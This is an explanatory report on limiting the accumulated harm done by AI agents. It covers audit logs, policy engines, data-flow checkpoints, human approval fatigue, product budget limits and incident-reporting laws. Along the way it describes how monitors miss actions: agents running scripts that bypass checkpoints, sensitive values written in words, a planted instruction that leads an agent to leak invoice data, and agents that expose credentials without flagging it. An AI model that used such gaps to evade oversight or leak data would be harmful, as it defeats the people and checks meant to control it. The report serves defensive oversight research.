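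All of this requires a record of who delegated what. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. The paper proposes measuring attribution completeness, the share of actions for which the whole chain can be recovered. If the retailer can trace 300 of 400 refunds back to the original request, its attribution completeness is 75%. Passing a task number along with every delegation would raise that percentage.

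Asking agents afterwards where a problem began is an unreliable way to trace it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether agents working in a chain could tell where an omission had entered. GPT-4.1 Mini named the first agent as the source in 95% of cases, almost regardless of where the omission occurred. Its answers carried about 2% of the information needed to locate the source, compared with about 31% for a Claude model's answers.

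Sometimes no single agent is to blame. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests company law as a model, because it can hold a firm liable for what its employees do together. Similarly, the retailer can count every refund toward one company-wide limit without deciding which agent was responsible, though it still has to find out which agent to stop.

### Money, privacy and downtime

Refunds, exposed records and minutes of downtime have no common unit. One solution is to convert them all into a weighted score. Muruaga rates each resource from 0 to 1 on how many people or systems it affects (scope), how hard the effect is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. The default score is:

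0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

The last column shows how the scores would change if the three ratings had equal weight:

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Default score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
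| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Main company database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With the default weights, an outside email scores higher than a customer's record. Equal weights reverse that order, so the ranking depends on a choice of weights that measurement can't settle. Adding up the scores also gives odd results, since six calendar entries total 0.84, which is higher than the score for a single customer's personal record.

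The alternative is a separate limit for each kind of harm. Muruaga uses several of these alongside the score, including one for irreversible actions and one for computing costs. Zhu and Wang keep a separate balance for each unit and forbid unauthorised conversions between them, so an agent cannot exchange leftover money for extra disclosures. But an agent can still come close to all the limits at once, as it can with separate limits on emails and deletions.

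A company can set a separate limit for each kind of impact and also limit their combined total. Suppose the retailer's daily limits are $10,000, 100 customers and 60 minutes of downtime. On a day with $8,000 of refunds, 80 customers' records exposed and 48 minutes of downtime, each total is at 80% of its limit, and the three shares add up to 2.4. If the retailer also requires a review when the sum passes 2, this day will trigger one. The sum alone would not be enough, because an agent that spent nothing and caused no downtime could expose 200 customers' records without triggering a review.

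### Kaptein and colleagues' framework

Kaptein and colleagues propose a single structure for rules that depend on what has already happened, including what other agents have done. Before an agent acts, software called a policy engine evaluates the proposed action under each of the organisation's policies. Policy number j is a function with four inputs:

πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary permission check is a special case that ignores P and Σ.

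One of their example policies is meant to prevent data leaks. Each tool labels the data it returns with a sensitivity level. If the proposed action sends data outside the organisation, the policy returns:

highest level read so far ÷ highest possible level

Otherwise it returns 0. If record levels go up to 4, an agent that has read a level 3 record scores 0 for saving a file internally and 0.75 for emailing an outsider.

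Another example is the information barrier that financial firms keep between staff who advise on confidential deals and staff who trade. Suppose an advisory agent reads a file about a pending deal, and the engine records this in Σ. If the agent then tries to give a task to a trading agent, the policy returns 1 because the action involves the other side of the barrier, even though both agents have acted within their own permissions.

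The engine combines the results of all the policies into one score for the step:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Suppose a third policy's score rises with the length of the path, reaching 0.2 at step 40 and 1 at step 200. At step 40, the combined score for the outside email is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80. The engine lets the action through, pauses it for a correction or a person's approval, or blocks it and ends the task, depending on thresholds that the organisation sets.

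The organisation also has a risk budget, B. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while meeting this condition:

expected sum of v_T over all agents' tasks ≤ B

Here v_T is a task's score at its last step. With a budget of 0.1, the organisation could run 100 tasks at once that each end with a score of 0.001.

### Problems with the scores and the budget

The paper reports no experiment, and its scores are not yet probabilities. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a version of the engine that treats the scores as severity ratings because the data needed to calibrate them does not exist. A score of 0.75 may correspond to a violation three times in four or once in a hundred. Until someone measures how often violations occur at each score, a company cannot use the sum to estimate how many to expect.

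The formula for v would also be correct only if the policies' violations were independent. Suppose ten policies each return 0.1 because of the same suspicious file, and either all of them are violated or none is. The true probability of a violation is 10%, but the formula gives 65%. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula can also give too low a result, because if no two of the ten violations could occur together, the true probability would be 100%.

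A more serious problem is that the budget can omit violations that occur before a task's final action. Suppose the agent with the level 3 record emails an outsider, the engine lets the email through after a warning, and the agent then finishes by saving an internal note. Under the data-leak policy, the email scores 0.75 and the note scores 0. v_T is the final action's score, so it is 0 and the task adds nothing to the total. If the engine had blocked the email and ended the task, v_T would have been 0.75, so preventing the leak would have added more to the total than allowing it.

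Kaptein and colleagues argue that each score already reflects the whole path. Each score does include the earlier steps that a policy considers, but the data-leak and barrier policies both return 0 when the latest action is harmless. A simple fix is to keep the highest score of any action the agent carried out, which would be 0.75 here, but this would still treat ten leaked emails like one. Adding the scores of all the actions carried out would give 7.5 for the ten emails, which is closer to what a limit on accumulated harm needs.

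The budget also covers only the tasks under way at any one moment. If every task takes an hour and the company always uses its full budget of 0.1, it should expect 2.4 violating tasks a day, or 876 a year. To limit the annual total, the company has to add up the scores of finished tasks as well.

When a company runs many agents, Kyvvu's shared record can miss a violation if several of them act at nearly the same time, because the record takes a moment to update. Kaptein and colleagues also leave open whether a sub-agent's violations should count towards the score of the agent that delegated the work. They suggest passing back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier labels, which would let the delegating agent's data-leak policy work after a delegation.

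### How OpenAgentFlow follows data between agents

The data-leak policy is based on the most sensitive data an agent has read, so it penalises even an email that contains none of that data. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks particular values, such as a phone number. In the paper's opening example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The sales agent may have no way of knowing where the figures came from.

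OpenAgentFlow puts one checkpoint between all the agents and the software they act on. The checkpoint converts each proposed action into a common format, whether the agent is clicking a button, typing into an app or calling a tool. When a tool returns a sensitive value, the checkpoint records the value and its source. It then searches every later action in the session for that value, whichever agent proposes the action, so it does not rely on an agent's account of where data came from.

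In one test, an agent looks up a contact and tries to write the phone number in a calendar entry. The checkpoint blocks the entry, removes the number and allows the cleaned version. When the same number later appears in an alarm label, the checkpoint blocks it again, because the number stays in the record even after it is removed from the calendar entry. In another test, an agent looks up the same contact but writes only the agenda and meeting time, and the checkpoint allows every step.

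The checkpoint applies fixed rules first and then searches for recorded values. Language models judge cases that these two stages cannot settle. On 300 test cases, of which 172 were violations, the results were:

| Method | Violations blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (a rule-based monitor), current action only | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard (a content filter), current action only | 77.9% | 0% |
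| AgentSpec with the session's history | 94.2% | 8.6% |
| OpenAgentFlow | 95.3% | 7.8% |

AgentSpec did much better with the history than without it, and OpenAgentFlow was hardly better than AgentSpec with history. The gap was wider on a second set of 200 cases, where AgentSpec with history blocked 23.4% of harmless actions and OpenAgentFlow blocked 6.4%. But Llama Guard's result suggests that many violations in the first set were easy to spot from the final message alone, for example because it contained a phone number, so that set is a weak test of whether a system can follow data.

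The first set also included ten disguised values and ten harmless ones that looked sensitive, such as order numbers. The fixed rules and the search for recorded values missed all ten disguised values and blocked all ten harmless ones. With the language models added, the system still missed eight violations in the set. An agent could get a phone number past the search by writing it in words, even without intending to hide it.

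Chen and colleagues also tested the system on 1,220 recorded actions from AgentDojo. The system caught 96.6% of the unsafe actions and interfered with 2.0% of the safe ones. When the same large language model judged every action directly, it interfered with 11.4% of the safe ones. This is the system's strongest result, but it comes mainly from the language models and the rules for when to consult them, not from following values. The direct evidence on chains that cross several apps and agents is three worked examples with a total of 14 steps.

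On an emulated Android phone, where agents controlled real apps, the system blocked 82.5% of violations in 98 runs. The difference arose partly because agents strayed from their tasks and never attempted the action the researchers had expected.

OpenAgentFlow detects forbidden transfers but does not add anything up. Its record of values could help with counting, since a customer's email address that appears through three tools is evidence of one person, not three. But the record lasts for only one session, so if an agent saved a value on Monday and sent it in a new session on Thursday, the record would not show where the value came from.

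### Harm that appears late

A harmful action can depend on something the agent did properly months before. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes a medical practice's assistant that saves notes about patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication. The assistant retrieves the notes as relevant and includes patient A's details in its reply. There is no attacker, and saving the notes was part of the assistant's job.

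Counting violations over time cannot show that memory causes them. In one experiment, an agent worked on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory. The emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. A retailer that sees its agent's violations rise should also check whether the agent's work has changed.

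To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents the same 40 requests after every 200 past interactions, and counted only violations that disappeared when they removed the memory. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for several designs that search the whole memory, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent events. The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates don't represent everyday use. With randomly chosen requests, the rate was lower but showed the same rise.

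Another test used OpenClaw and a similar program, with 20 programming tasks and up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes. Exposure of passwords and other credentials increased with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and program. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

A ledger of actions works badly for such cases. By the time patient B writes, a 30-day ledger no longer includes the agent's reading of patient A's file. The practice would also have to measure what the agent still holds, such as the number of patients whose details are in its memory. That number falls only when someone deletes notes. A check when the agent retrieves information can help too. The researchers' monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical office before the agent replied, although its other scores imply that nearly half its alarms were false.

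### Actions outside the log and the privacy cost of keeping one

An action that bypasses the checkpoint is not counted in the total. If an agent writes a program that emails 200 customers, the log may show a single step, "run program". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such programs in a closed environment that reports each operation separately. OpenAgentFlow does not cover actions that bypass its checkpoint, and Zhu and Wang's proofs assume that agents cannot bypass the checkpoint.

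A company can look for missing actions by comparing its ledger with records that the agents do not control. If the ledger shows $900 of refunds and the bank statement shows $1,350, the ledger is missing $450. The company can check emails in a similar way, using the email provider's list of sent messages. Both checks find missing actions only after they have happened, and some actions, such as copying a file to a personal device, may leave no outside record at all.

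More complete logs also create a privacy risk. To count distinct customers over 30 days, the retailer has to keep a 30-day list of whose records its agents read. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an audit log "contains the sensitive data it aims to protect". They suggest keeping the scores and decisions easily accessible to auditors and storing the content of each step separately, under stricter access and retention rules.

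How much data the company has to keep depends on which limit it enforces. A spending limit needs only amounts, times and the principal. The data-leak policy needs one number per task, the highest sensitivity level so far. A count of distinct customers needs a code for each customer but not the contents of the record. Following values from agent to agent is the most intrusive, because the checkpoint has to store the phone numbers and addresses it searches for, or something that can be matched against them. If OpenAgentFlow kept its record for months to catch slow leaks, it would build up sensitive data from every agent in the company, which a thief could steal by breaking into one system.

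## What happens when a limit is reached, in products and official guidance

When an agent reaches a limit, the software around it can do anything from making a note to ending the session. The table lists six responses, from the mildest to the strictest, for a refund agent that has reached its daily limit:

| Response | What the software does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs that the total has passed the limit | Actions that staff can check and reverse later |
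| Slow down | Allows at most ten refunds an hour | Unusual activity that may be legitimate |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | Refuses the refund and gives the model the reason | Tasks with a safer way to get the same result |
| Pause for referral | Holds the refund until an employee decides | Irreversible actions, if someone is available |
| Narrow permissions | Lets the agent look up orders and draft refunds, but not pay | Irreversible actions, if nobody is available |
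| Stop | Ends the session | A compromised agent, or losses the company cannot afford |

A record is enough when mistakes are easy to reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting where a second model, called a classifier, replaces most of the user's approvals. The coding agent can edit files inside a project without a check, because developers can review those edits afterwards through version control. A record does not help once a confidential file has been sent to an outsider.

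Slowing an agent down gives people more time to notice a problem. If the refund agent issues 50 refunds an hour at $90 each, it pays out $9,000 in two hours, compared with $1,800 at ten refunds an hour. The total keeps growing even at the slower rate, so a problem that nobody notices for 12 hours overnight would cost up to $10,800.

Asking the agent to reconsider lets work continue after a false alarm. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the model receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent may still propose variations of the same harmful action, so this response needs a limit on the number of refusals. RATION's caps instead rise after each refusal.

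Narrowing an agent's permissions lets harmless work continue when nobody is available to decide. Sahoo's military proposal, for example, restricts a drone to reversible actions before its budget runs out and it needs re-authorisation.

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how the software company Dayos uses several of these responses for IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests by itself. These are easily reversed, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The level of control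 depends on the type of request, not on how many the agent has already handled.

Stopping an agent immediately when it reaches a limit can be less safe than a milder response. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and the software stops it halfway, some records may be missing from both databases. The company should let the agent finish or reverse the current step before stopping it, unless that step is itself the danger.

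### How well people review an agent's requests

A referral is useful only if the person who receives it examines the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier article reported 93%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.

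An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
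| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more dangerous commands than the classifier alone.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

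Its data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a model graded the harm.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. With so few examples, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

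#### The claim that people miss a third of risky commands

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across about 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 games, the average player missed one threat in three.

Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes a whole disk, and 35.0% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading stored passwords. No category had a miss rate above 35.0%, so players probably missed somewhat less than a third of all threats.

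Players did worst when the danger was in the agent's history. The most-missed command appeared to run a routine analysis script. A log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address, but players approved it 64.7% of the time. They also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files.

The miss rate was about 33% in the game and about 86% in Anthropic's experiment, and neither figure is a general rate for human review. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, and players knew to look for them, whereas Anthropic's testers met one unexpected threat during a session of routine work. Anthropic's setup is closer to everyday use, although the game's time pressure may have made its players less careful.

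### Why more prompts can mean less scrutiny

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. After 50 harmless requests, a person expects the next one to be harmless too, and each prompt interrupts other work. Part of the decline may also be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were quick to click from the start.

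Extra prompts can therefore reduce the number of dangerous actions that people catch. Suppose a company's prompts cover ten dangerous commands and its reviewers catch 17% of them, or 1.7 on average. If the company adds so many prompts that the rate falls to 5%, the prompts must cover 34 dangerous commands for reviewers to catch the same number. Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer shows the same effect.

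People may also turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the software to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. The study counts only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

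*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, so this difference does not mean that awareness makes people careless.

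One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code produced 84% fewer permission prompts when it ran commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the commands can affect. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it gradually widens what the agent can do, and no one reviews the overall result.

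Another remedy is to ask users to approve something larger than one command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. A limit on a running total also produces few prompts. With a limit of $10,000, the refund agent interrupts an employee once, after 111 refunds, instead of 111 times. The employee then has to judge the whole sequence of refunds.

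### What a reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how different approval screens affect such judgements. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

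The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four screens. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
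| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quotes the user's original restriction and identifies the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own records instead of the agent's description. It also describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, with links to the supporting log entries. For the invoices, the screen reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send them to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the restriction.

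Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant information, and the further benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment for other factors, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest a single sentence may be too short for these cases and a diagram of the links might work better.

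Real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did, so they might become less attentive. They would also need about 3.7 hours to make 400 separate decisions at 33.2 seconds each.

The screen depends on a monitor that tracks which files and data went into each new file. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. When the monitor could block actions automatically, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. The agents used small models, and the tests were variations on only 24 scenarios.

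With incomplete records, the monitor caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Blocking every unclear case then let the agent complete only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unclear cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. Software would then block the clear violations, and people would review fewer requests.

Reviewers need context to judge a running total. For the 111 refunds, the employee should see the amount paid, how much of it the company could recover, how the day compares with a normal one, and a random sample of claims. The screen should also state what approval allows, because releasing one more $90 refund is a much smaller decision than giving the agent a new $10,000 limit.

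### What product limits count

Several companies that supply tools for running agents document limits of their own. The table compares what they count and what happens at the limit:

| Source | What it counts | Whether the count outlasts a session | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Model costs, tokens and working time | No, each new session gets a new budget | The session stops |
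| GitHub | AI Credits, its unit for model use | The software saves usage for when a session resumes | The user must decide before work continues |
| AWS's guidance | Costs, reasoning cycles and tool calls | The daily budget does, but the cap on tool calls is per session | The agent slows down, then stops |
| Anthropic | Actions that the classifier has blocked | No, the count is per session | The user approves actions manually, or the process ends if nobody is present |

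Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software, describes limits that are off by default. All the agents in a session can share one budget, which carries over from one message to the next but resets when a new session starts. With a limit of $0.50 per session, the roughly 750 sessions that Holloran ran in five months could have cost about $375 in total without any session exceeding its limit. To continue after a stop, the user has to edit the settings file, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking a button.

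GitHub documents a similar limit for developers who build on its Copilot agent. When the credits run out, the application has to ask the user before the next model call. This cost limit has little to do with permission. GitHub's sample code sets a limit of 30 credits and also approves every permission request automatically.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes advice instead of a fixed limit. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day. It advises companies to enforce these budgets outside the agent, so that a manipulated agent cannot bypass them, and to do so before each call, with "pre-invocation checks, not alerts after the fact". It also recommends slowing agents down during sustained heavy use and stopping sessions that are out of control.

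AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* adds alarms for unusual activity, such as a burst of tool calls. At its highest maturity level, the alarm thresholds update automatically from recent activity, so a slow increase in activity could raise them without anyone noticing.

Claude Code's auto mode instead counts the actions its classifier blocks. It returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This can catch an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, but it doesn't count actions the classifier allows. False alarms also count toward the limit. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests, and at that rate an agent would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 harmless actions.

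OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also reduces the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Codex uses a sandbox in place of some approvals, as GitHub Copilot does. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks with planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. The tests used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, so they left out some of OpenAI's safeguards. When Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, asks for wider permissions, it explains why the command is risky. All these methods help decide whether to allow a particular action, but a company would still need a limit on the total.

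### Whether the limits measure harm

Three of the four sources in the table count what it costs to run the agent, which can be far less than the harm it does. If each of the retailer's 400 refunds used one cent of model time, the whole day would cost $4 to run, so a Docker budget of $5 would let the agent pay out all $36,000. Auto mode's count would stay at zero if the classifier allowed every payment.

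A cap on tool calls comes closer to limiting accumulated exposure. If each $90 refund takes three calls, a cap of 500 calls stops the agent after 166 refunds, or $14,940. But the cap counts an order lookup the same as a payout, and it resets with each session.

Cost limits can reduce harm indirectly, because an agent that has stopped can do no further damage. They work best against an agent stuck in an expensive loop and badly when a harmful action costs little, such as deleting a database, which may take a single call. They can also stop a harmless agent, such as a research agent that spends $50 reading public documents.

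Docker checks its limits between turns, and GitHub checks usage after each model call, so spending can slightly exceed the limit in both. Docker's example shows a session with a limit of $0.03 that stopped at $0.0312. This hardly matters for model costs, but if a company checked a limit on payments the same way, the agent could make a $50,000 transfer before the software compared the total with the limit. A limit on irreversible actions therefore needs part of it to be reserved before each action, as in an irreversibility budget.

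A company that wants to limit harm can add its own count where the action takes place, such as in the payment system. AWS recommends putting cost limits at a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through, and a limit on refunds could go there too.

### Advice from Singapore and a report for Australia

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. The government's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures to organisations. Conventus Law, a legal publication, notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

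IMDA advises organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. One of its examples is "making a payment above a predefined amount". This threshold applies to each payment separately, so there is no running total to carry over to the next session. IMDA's framework also warns of "compounding effects", but its example is of an error that spreads, where a false stock figure causes later steps to order too much or too little.

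IMDA's advice on human review is more useful for cumulative limits. It recognises that constant approval requests cause alert fatigue and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The May version adds monitoring of how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If an employee approves 100 long requests in two seconds each, the company can conclude that the employee isn't reading them.

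For OpenClaw, IMDA also recommends enforcing approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. Yue's agent lost such a rule when the software compressed her conversation.

The Australian report by Reid and colleagues is useful here mainly because it distinguishes three settings by who can act when something goes wrong. The government paid for the report, but the report is neither law nor official policy, and it states that it "does not make policy recommendations".

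If one organisation runs all the agents, it can apply a common limit and stop every agent at once. If several organisations use a shared marketplace, each can stop only its own agents, so a limit on the marketplace's total needs rules that all of them have accepted. On the open internet, no central authority can apply a common limit or stop every agent. If the same fraud costs 1,000 retailers $5,000 each, every retailer may be within its own limit and nobody may notice the $5 million total. Reid and colleagues also warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene", a problem that referring cases to a person cannot solve.

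### Incident reports in California and New York

Two US state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not to a retailer that only uses such a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same computing threshold.

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, with the harm "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or theft by the model. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) uses nearly the same words as the California law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms the match.

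Neither law specifies when several events count as one incident. Suppose copies of one model, without supervision, trick 30,000 companies into paying $50,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. The thefts pass the threshold if a regulator treats them as one incident because they share a cause, but no single theft comes close. The US rule on cash deposits avoids this problem by stating which transactions a bank must add together.

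The duty to report applies to four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them
- death or injury after a loss of control over a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

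A single injury can therefore be enough, but many small financial losses are not unless they count as one catastrophe.

In California, a developer must report "any critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For less powerful models, reporting in California is "encouraged, but not required".

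According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Near misses of those kinds therefore don't have to be reported, even though a series of them could warn of a larger failure.

California will also publish yearly summaries from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. The laws call for "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents that officials have reviewed. These summaries could reveal a pattern among serious incidents, but they do not have to include smaller ones, and developers do not have to act when incidents reach a particular total.
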